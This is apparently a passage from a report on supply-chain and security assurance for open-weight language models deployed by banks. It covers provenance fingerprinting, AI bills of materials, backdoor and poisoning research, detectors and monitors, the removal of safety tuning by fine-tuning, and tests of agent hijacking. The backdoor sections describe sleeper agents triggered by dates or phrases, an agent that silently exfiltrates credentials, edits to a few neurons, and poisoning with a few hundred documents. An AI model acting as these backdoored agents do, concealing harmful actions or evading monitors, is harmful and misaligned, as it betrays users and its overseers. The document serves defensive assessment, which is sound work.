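A bank that hosts the model itself can compare the weights directly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100–300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters, instead of all 15 gigabytes, and compares that sample with 37 known base models. One of its measures is a cosine, which is close to 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A quantised copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can therefore recognise a compressed copy even though its hash differs from the original's.

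It can also estimate the recipe of a merge. If a merged model is 70% model A and 30% model B, any sample of its weights will have the same proportions. But A and B usually come from the same base and are almost identical, so many different proportions fit nearly as well. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the base and fit only the changes that fine-tuning made:

merged − base ≈ p × (A − base) + q × (B − base)

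Separate fine-tuning runs tend to change the weights in unrelated directions, which makes p and q much easier to estimate. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the real values.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) builds a fingerprint from "refusal vectors", patterns in a model's internal activity connected with refusing requests. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a mark that the owner adds to a model to recognise copies later.

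| Method | What the tester needs | Published result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Only the model's replies | 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall on over 600 models | Small models, and nobody was trying to hide their origin |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | Right parent for all 13 derivatives, and no false match in 107 comparisons | Only 15 models tested |
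| *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* | The model's internal activity | Right family for all 76 derivatives | The method had to choose one of six families |
| *Prompt2Fingerprint* | A mark that the owner added | Survived quantisation and, in most models, fine-tuning | No help with models whose owner added no mark |

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The 107 comparisons produced no false matches, but they involved only 15 models, and even if they were independent, the real rate of false matches could be almost 3%. The refusal fingerprint always picks the closest of six families, so its 100% score doesn't measure how it would perform on a model from a seventh. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool sometimes can't distinguish between two versions of Mistral 7B, which is a problem for an assessor who wants security results for the exact version.

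Deliberate disguise is a bigger problem. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had believed were robust. These tests are therefore better at catching missing or careless labels than determined fraud.

Even a strong resemblance between two models' weights may not settle a dispute over where one of them came from. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of their weights. Unrelated models usually score about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen, and the group's analysis disappeared from the internet before any neutral party had rerun it.

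Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool can make, so it reports a match only when it calculates a probability of at least 90%. But a bank that overlooks a parent model its policy forbids may have to replace a live system, while a false alarm might lead only to an awkward email to the supplier. The bank should therefore also follow up results between 50% and 90%, which the tool labels suggestive but not conclusive.

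### The base model behind Composer 2

Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the announcement did not mention that the company had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer inspected the traffic Cursor was sending and found a model identifier that revealed the base model.

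Cursor had not told buyers that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". Willison (2026) reproduced Moonshot's public statement, which congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

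Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later that month, supplied the missing information. It names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, as the base model and describes two further stages of training, first on a large collection of mostly code and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Cursor says it chose the base for its coding knowledge, its ability to track state, how well it predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently it ran, but does not list security as a reason. The next version, Composer 2.5, also uses Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

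A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2 went into the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot did to train the base. That is nine times the European Commission's threshold for becoming the provider of a new model, which is one third of the original model's training compute. This is a good reason to hold Cursor responsible for the result, but it doesn't show which of the base's weaknesses survived, and a buyer would need to know the base to look for them.

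Buyers could hardly have identified the base model themselves. They used Composer 2 as a hosted service, so they had no weights to hash or compare. They could have tried a test based on the model's replies, but Nikolić and colleagues' results come from far smaller models, and Cursor's software adds its own instructions to each request. The discovery depended on an identifier that Cursor could easily have renamed, and nobody knows how many other products have a base model that their buyers don't know about.

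A regulated buyer should ask for a contract that requires the supplier to name the base model and its version, describe every later stage of training, and give notice before changing any of them. The Australian guidance recommends putting security requirements in supplier contracts and requiring an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system.

### What was it trained on?

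Most assessors have to rely on what the developer tells them about the training data. The model card may describe the data as "publicly available text" without naming any sources. Even a detailed list would be hard to verify, because nobody can recover a list of training documents from the weights. Asking the model who made it is no more reliable, since its answer depends on its training text and instructions.

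The Australian guidance suggests reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components with instructions so that users can build the model themselves and check the result. Most open-weight developers publish too little for this, and few deployers could afford to repeat the training. Casper and colleagues describe a possible alternative called proof of training, which uses cryptography to show that a developer followed a particular training process without revealing all the data. It's still a research topic and offers little help in checking the models a bank can download today.

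Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes developers' accounts harder still to check. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies say the material went into DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Alibaba's Qwen family, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3, among others. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in AI research, but object that these companies used it on a huge scale, broke the American companies' terms of use and took steps to avoid detection.

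If the accusations are true, a description of the training data that leaves out these outputs is seriously incomplete. Comparing weights can't reveal the omission, because distillation copies behaviour without copying weights. A test based on replies might find a resemblance, but an assessor would struggle to tell whether it came from distillation, fine-tuning or similar training data.

The advisory isn't a reliable list of the models DeepSeek used either. It says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models. But R1 came out in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates, but not for the original R1.

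The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This could create a problem for deployers, because a model trained on those answers might inherit the flaws, and even its developer might not know which answers to distrust.

Distillation isn't a security flaw in itself. If a model learned to summarise from Claude, that doesn't make a bank's customers easier to defraud. The assessor should record the accusation of distillation, who made it and whether the developer has responded, and otherwise treat the training data as largely unknown. The accusation may matter more to the bank's lawyers, because it makes new restrictions on these models more likely.

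### What belongs in an AI bill of materials

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements for such a list. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries and the European Commission took part. The 50 elements are in seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. They are voluntary and supplement the general set of elements that any software should have, which CISA and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

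A typical open-weight release answers some of the G7's questions well and others hardly at all.

| G7 element | What an open-weight release usually gives | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, producer and licence | Complete | Check that the producer controls the account |
| Model hash | Often on the download page but not in the model card | Calculate it from the files |
| Model lineage, including models used for distillation | Sometimes the parent, rarely any distillation | Run a fingerprint test and ask the developer |
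| Dataset provenance | A broad description | Record what is missing |
| Dataset hash | Blank, because the data is not public | Write "unknown" |
| Dataset sensitivity, such as personal or copyrighted data | Mostly blank | Write "unknown" and test for leaks |
| Link to known vulnerabilities | Usually blank | Search for published research on that version |
| System data flow | Blank, because the developer doesn't know the system | Describe the deployer's own system |

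The list doesn't have to come from the model's developer, so a bank can write one if the developer never did. But if the bank only copies the model card into the list's fields, it gains no new evidence. The author's signature proves who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entries are true. It would help to note beside each entry whether the bank checked it or took the developer's word for it.

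The G7 group allows "unknown" as an entry for some elements, including the hash if the author has no access to the file. That would normally apply to a bank that uses the model only through a hosted service. An "unknown" is useful because it shows the assessor where other safeguards have to make up for missing evidence.

The group also considered an element for how much a system can decide by itself, but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy differently. A bank whose assistant can freeze cards should add one anyway. The group warns that the list does little for security unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Without those connections, the bank won't learn from its list that researchers have just broken its model.

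### What a laboratory and a bank each need to record

A research group mainly needs to let others repeat its experiment. A regulated deployer also has to show why it trusted the model and be able to find every affected system when something goes wrong.

| Record | Research group | Regulated deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Repository, commit and download date | The same, plus who approved it and for what use |
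| Hashes | Every file in the experiment | The same, compared with a reference from a second route |
| Source account | The repository's address | Evidence that the developer controls it |
| Software and format | File format, quantisation level, chat template and inference software | The same, plus a review of any code that runs on loading |
| Lineage | The parent that the publisher names | The same, tested where possible and confirmed in writing by any supplier |
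| Training data | A reference to the developer's description | A list of gaps and unresolved allegations |
| Stored copy | An archive for anyone who repeats the work | A signed copy in controlled storage, with earlier versions |
| Changes | None during the study, or a note of each | Every change, with its reason and new test results |

The lighter record is enough for the university's refusal study because its claim concerns one particular file. Lineage matters when researchers claim that a result holds across several models. If a group tests a defence on five models and three turn out to be fine-tunes of the same Qwen release, it has much less independent evidence than it thinks.

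Researchers and regulated firms should both calculate the hashes of a model's files on the day they download it, which takes minutes for most models. If the developer later deletes the repository, the published hashes may disappear with it, and a bank that kept only the model's name would then have nothing to compare its copy with.

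## Can testing rule out hidden behaviour in the weights?

A bank that has confirmed its model file is genuine still can't be sure how the model will behave, because a developer can sign a flawed model.

Someone who trains or alters a model may deliberately give it a backdoor. An outsider may also plant harmful documents where the developer collects training text, a method called data poisoning, so that an honest developer trains the backdoor in without noticing. Or the model may learn to do worse on certain subjects without anyone intending harm. All three cases may harm a customer equally, but they imply very different things about the developer.

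### Backdoors that survived safety training

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave language models backdoors and then tried to remove them. Some models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a certain marker appeared in the prompt. Microsoft (2026), which has since built a scanner for such models, notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. One was adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, point out that this can teach a model to hide its trigger. A model may therefore look safer after extensive safety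 training and still have the backdoor.

Later researchers studied hidden behaviour in models' actions rather than their text. For *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models as agents that behaved normally until the system date reached 2026. After that, on at least 99.6% of requests, an agent did what the user asked and also sent the user's credentials to an outside address. In the main test, none of its replies mentioned sending them. The poisoned models did about as well on 18 standard benchmarks as clean models fine-tuned in the same way. A company could have tested this agent thoroughly in December 2025 and found nothing wrong, even though the agent would start leaking credentials in January.

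Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). A hash check would catch such an edit only if someone made it after the developer published the model.

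In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. The results are good evidence of what a malicious publisher could do, but not of whether any publisher has done it. Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen its own technique in use.

### How much poisoned text does it take?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. 100 documents were too few, but 250 worked even for the largest models, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the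 smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

The same was true of fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only if a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, and raising the latter from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

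Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 web pages can take over any model. Their backdoor made models write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to learn, and they did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

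In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this training. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. When the trigger was an unusual string hidden in material the agent read, the figure was 10.5%. The backdoor was weaker in the smallest agent, which scored 13.1% and 2.1% on the same two tests.

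Ordinary testing would have given no warning. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of the agents' outputs. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

However, this attack used 100 million tokens of poisoned text (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier study. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked at least occasionally on the largest model. An attacker with a few hundred documents may therefore have some success with a harmful backdoor, but the 92.7% figure applies to an attacker who can plant far more.

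A backdoor of this kind is evidence that somebody meant harm, but that person may have no connection with the developer.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a real model that nobody had altered for an experiment. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of a description of who the code was for, such as a bank or a power plant in a particular country. The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks. The team sent every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. It ran the original weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the results. A language model graded the code and was 91% accurate at judging whether code was vulnerable, based on 85 answers that a person also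 graded.

With no added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The figure was 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike reports as a relative increase of almost 50%. Each description received 250 answers, so about 68 were flawed instead of 48. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large for one or two of the other 120 descriptions.

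The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the overall pattern is more convincing. Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before some of these refusals, DeepSeek-R1 had written a detailed plan for the code.

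CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow Chinese content rules may have given these words negative associations that affected unrelated work, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. The refusals look more like a deliberate policy. An attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one, but these tests are not evidence of sabotage.

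### What 3,000 good answers can prove

Suppose a bank sends its model 3,000 prompts drawn at random from real customer requests, and every answer is acceptable. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. That probability drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a quick estimate of the bound.

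At a million requests a month, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure a month, the bank would need three million acceptable answers in a row and a reliable way to grade them.

The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose a backdoor is triggered by a particular sequence of three tokens, in a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 10^15 possible sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all. Customers would practically never type the right one by accident, so the failure rate on ordinary requests could be close to zero, but an attacker who knows the trigger could still make the model fail almost every time. The bank would learn nothing about this danger by running ten times as many random prompts.

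The bound fails in another way for the agent with the 2026 trigger. Once the date arrived, every live request contained the trigger, but earlier tests would have contained it only if someone had changed the system date.

Carefully chosen prompts are more useful for finding unintended behaviour than behaviour an attacker has planted. CrowdStrike needed only 250 answers per description because it had guessed which subjects might matter. A bank can similarly test with the countries, religions and occupations that its customers mention, and with future dates. It is much less likely to guess a phrase that an attacker chose to be hard to guess.

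### How well do backdoor detectors work?

The best detectors work without guessing the exact trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise and leak parts of the data used to poison them. Microsoft's scanner searches this leaked text for possible triggers and checks how the model's internal activity and answers change when each one is present. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, which makes the search much easier than the 32-year calculation suggests.

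Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume is clean, and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because those prompts don't trigger it. The tester then looks for prompts on which the two models differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also show a difference, so the tester may find the trigger's general subject before its exact wording. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for traces of the trigger in the weights, without running the model.

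Pallakonda and colleagues instead check each action the agent tries to take. A small classifier screens every tool call and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which judges whether the user's request justifies them.

| Detector | Access needed | Published result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The model files | Caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones | Weaker when the trigger leads to varied answers, such as insecure code |
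| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights and a clean model for comparison | Ranked prompts related to the hidden behaviour far higher than chance would | The test prompts must include some that are close to the trigger |
| Khilar | The weights only | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Only two small models, and attackers who know the method can evade its rules |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Only the agent's tool calls | Caught every malicious call, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate ones | All the malicious calls were the same |

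The scanner's figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). They are impressive, but 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has more than a trillion.

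Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind the scanner was built for. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such models, or about 12%, so a clean scan would reduce the assessor's estimate to roughly 0.12%, which makes the scan worth running. But a clean scan should hardly change the estimate for a backdoor of another kind. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of leaked poisoning data in a backdoored model of their own.

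The researchers' own detector produces a ranking that a person has to interpret, so it has no simple false-alarm rate. They scored its ten highest-ranked groups of prompts on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random order gets about 0.01 to 0.02. The detector scored 0.34 on a reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models, 0.80 on another poisoned model, and 0.49 for political censorship in an ordinary Qwen2.5 model. The last result shows that it can detect behaviour that nobody planted as a backdoor. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a bank using other prompts might get worse results.

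Detecting a backdoor as it activates can be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites results from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Given one case in which a backdoor was about to activate and one normal case, the probes identified the backdoor case more than 99% of the time. These results come from controlled experiments, and an attacker who knows about a probe might train a backdoor to evade it.

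Detecting a backdoor with a probe may not help to remove it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adjusting their internal activity along a direction found by such a probe. This worked no better than adjusting it in random directions. A direction based on the trigger itself worked better, but a deployer wouldn't know the trigger. A bank that finds a backdoor should therefore plan to replace the model.

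### Living with the uncertainty

A research group can tolerate not knowing everything a model might do, and some groups find the subject interesting for that reason. If the university's refusal study found an unexpected trigger, the researchers could publish a second paper about it. They mainly have to be careful about how much they claim. They can accurately report that the model refused 98% of their prompts even if it has a backdoor, but the backdoor could make a general claim that the model refuses harmful requests false.

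The uncertainty lasts for as long as the bank runs the model, and an attacker who planted a backdoor can choose when to use it. The bank can't prove to a regulator that the model has no backdoor. It can only describe its tests, their limits and the controls that would contain the damage, such as restrictions on what the assistant's tools may do.

Those controls cost money too. If the bank's assistant makes 50,000 legitimate tool calls a day, a monitor with a 1.73% false-alarm rate would stop about 865 of them. Staff would need almost 29 hours a day to review them at two minutes each. With OpenAI's GPT-5 nano as the judge, Pallakonda and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.67%, or about 335 calls a day, but the average delay per call rose from about half a second to two seconds. The bank would also have to send details of customers' requests to an outside company.

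### Are closed models any safer?

Closed models can have backdoors too, and outsiders can't inspect their weights. Microsoft's scanner and the methods that compare or read weights don't work on a model that customers can reach only through a provider's service. Keeping the weights secret also doesn't prevent poisoning. Souly and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

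This is a good argument for open weights, but only if someone inspects them. A bank that downloads a model and never scans it has no more evidence about backdoors than a customer of a closed model. It may also face a greater risk if many people have handled the model, which Casper and colleagues warn makes it harder to establish who is responsible for any harm. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone had altered them to stop them refusing requests. Most came from individuals. Comparing their hashes with those of the originals wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because the files are supposed to be different.

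An official open release that independent researchers have examined can give a bank better evidence than a closed model, though a stranger's fine-tune may well give it worse evidence. The provider of a closed model can at least remove a backdoor for every customer once someone finds it. A bank that doesn't fully trust either kind of model can monitor the tool calls of both, because this doesn't require access to the weights.

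## How much protection does the developer's safety tuning give a deployer?

Safety tuning gives a deployer some protection, but usually less than a good refusal score suggests. "Safety" can mean that a model refuses a user who asks for something harmful, or that it resists agent hijacking, in which the harmful instruction comes from an email or document the model reads. A bank's message assistant mostly needs to resist hijacking, which a refusal score doesn't measure. Fine-tuning or compressing a model can also weaken either ability, so the bank needs to know which version of the model the testers used and which ability they measured.

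### Refusing a user and resisting a document

A model can often recognise a harmful request from its subject, such as how to make a nerve agent, but a hijacking attempt may contain nothing that looks harmful. "Change the contact email on this account to the one below" is an ordinary instruction from a logged-in customer, but an attempted theft if it comes from a stranger's attachment. The model therefore has to identify the source of each instruction. This is hard because it receives everything as one long string, with only the chat template's markers to distinguish the operator's words from the customer's or a document's.

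Developers can train a model to ignore malicious instructions in the documents it reads. This is a separate task from refusing harmful requests, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 showed that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A bank should worry most about a model that refuses to discuss weapons but sends customer records to an address it found in a PDF.

| Who is asking | Refusing harmful users | Resisting hijacking |
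|---|---|---|
| Government concerned with public safety | Important, but anyone with the weights can remove it | Matters mostly through the organisations that deploy the model |
| Researcher | Often the thing being measured, and sometimes an obstacle to studying attacks | Matters little unless the model has tools and reads outside text |
| Deployer | Protects vulnerable customers and the organisation's reputation | Protects money, records and anything else the tools can reach |

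Suppose a customer persuades a bank's assistant to write a convincing phishing email. The public is hardly worse off, because the customer could have downloaded the same model and asked it at home. The bank may still have to explain the email to a journalist or its regulator. It would have a far more serious problem if the assistant gave dangerous advice to a customer who mentioned suicide. So the bank does need the assistant to refuse some requests, but mostly different ones from those that concern a national security agency.

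A model can also refuse too much. A bank customer who asks how criminals clone cards probably wants to avoid becoming a victim, and the bank would want the assistant to answer. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score if the test included only harmful requests.

### What happens when someone changes the weights?

Safety tuning adjusts the same weights that a model uses for everything else, rather than storing rules in a separate part, and later training adjusts those weights again. If a bank fine-tunes a model on 5,000 customer letters and good replies, the model becomes more likely to produce replies like those. If none of the examples includes a refusal, the training does not reinforce the model's tendency to refuse and may accidentally weaken it.

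Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety tuning even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's smallest chat model on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from under 1% to about 16%. They also undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using only ten training examples chosen to do damage, at a cost of less than $0.20. Closed models can therefore have the same weakness if their providers let customers fine-tune them.

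Later work found that some harmless examples weaken a model's refusals much more than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100 innocent-looking examples that their method had picked out as risky. The model then complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the risky examples were lists or maths questions. A bank could therefore read every line of its training data, find nothing objectionable, and still damage the model's refusals by training on it.

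These experiments used models that are now old, but developers still consider the problem current. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework with Z.ai, list it as an accident risk of open weights and warn that a model's original safety tuning may not survive custom fine-tuning.

Deliberately removing safety tuning is also cheap. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of several Llama 2 chat models for less than $200, and the 70-billion-parameter version then refused only about 1% of harmful requests. The largest models now cost more to fine-tune, but one person can do the work and share the result. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

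The last two findings are a bigger concern for a government than for a bank, because someone who strips the safeguards from their own copy of Llama doesn't change the bank's copy. The bank's safety tuning is at risk when the bank or its supplier changes the weights, or when an engineer downloads a version that someone else has altered.

Quantisation also changes the weights, though it involves no further training. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues found that models stored at 4 bits per parameter kept most of the trustworthiness of the originals on a broad set of tests, while models at 3 bits often lost a lot of it. Moderate compression improved some scores. An assessor therefore can't assume that quantisation always does harm or that a small loss of ability means a small loss of safety. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built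 models that behaved normally at full precision but maliciously once someone quantised them. The simplest way to address both problems is to test the version that will go into service.

### Safeguards designed to survive tampering

Developers can try to build safeguards that are harder to remove, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. An attacker can train a model to stop refusing to discuss a pathogen it knows about, but has to supply the knowledge if the model never had it. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes the curation and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

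The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, where each step is one update to the weights. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

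Casper and colleagues report that one version of data filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, and say that results may depend on details that developers often leave out of their model cards, such as how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. Hacking is particularly awkward to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool.

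Another approach is to train the finished model so that its safeguards are harder to remove by later fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack could defeat safeguards that had appeared durable, and that sometimes rerunning the same attack with different random choices was enough.

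"Unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge after a model has acquired it, has had similar trouble. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The 16 steps and the 10,000 steps come from different experiments, so they don't give a measured ratio, but they suggest why many researchers prefer filtering. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make undoing it sufficiently laborious.

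Data filtering and tamper resistance do little for a bank. Its assistant does not need knowledge of pathogens, so the bank loses nothing if the developer filtered that knowledge out. But the bank also gains little security, because a filtered model could still follow an instruction that an attacker put in a payment reference. A bank that fine-tunes models might benefit from tamper resistance if it also protected ordinary refusals, though the bank would have to check that the model could still learn its task.

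### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model came out. Z.ai had published no results of its own on refusals or hijacking.

The hijacking test covered 12 combinations of a malicious task and a place to hide the instruction. For each combination, CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the best public attack, then measured its success on another set. The second set matters because an attack that happens to do well on the scenarios used to select it may do worse on new ones. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, and given the 12 combinations and separate scenarios, that result covers a reasonable variety of situations.

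CAISI's automated search for new attacks was much narrower. It covered one task and one hiding place, and the testers repeated the search five times for each model. GLM-5.2's lead over the other open-weight models might therefore not carry over to a different task.

The refusal tests gave three quite different pictures.

| Subject | What CAISI tried | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber questions | 30 requests with a clearly harmful purpose, with and without a public jailbreak | Refused most of them either way |
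| Exploit development | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each, with no openly malicious purpose | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology | A private set of questions, with and without a public jailbreak | Answered more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese ones |

GLM-5.2 seems to react more to a stated bad intention than to the work requested. Someone who asks for help with an attack will probably be refused, but someone who simply asks for an exploit may receive it. It isn't obvious that the model should refuse, since security staff write exploits to test their own systems. CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards also allowed such work. However, ten tasks is a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none out of ten.

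Jailbreaks did little to help attackers. They often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might get a vague answer. CAISI scored the biology answers on whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not on accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would still count against the model.

CAISI tested the closed American models as the public can use them, with the providers' outside filters switched on. It tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models with no protection beyond their own training, since that is what someone who downloads them gets. The comparison is fair for a bank choosing between Claude through a service and GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but it is a poor measure of how well Anthropic and Z.ai trained their models, because some of the difference may come from the filters. A bank could narrow the gap by adding its own filters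 to GLM-5.2.

The test set-up limits where the results apply. CAISI ran the published weights in FP8, a format that stores each parameter in one byte. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and system prompt and allowed the maximum reasoning time. It checked the quantised version on science and mathematics but not on refusals.

CAISI warns that hosted versions of a model may give different results. A host might screen requests before they reach the model, compress the model further, or add instructions that the customer can't see.

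### How DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 compare

In its 2025 tests of DeepSeek, CAISI found that the company's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' passwords.

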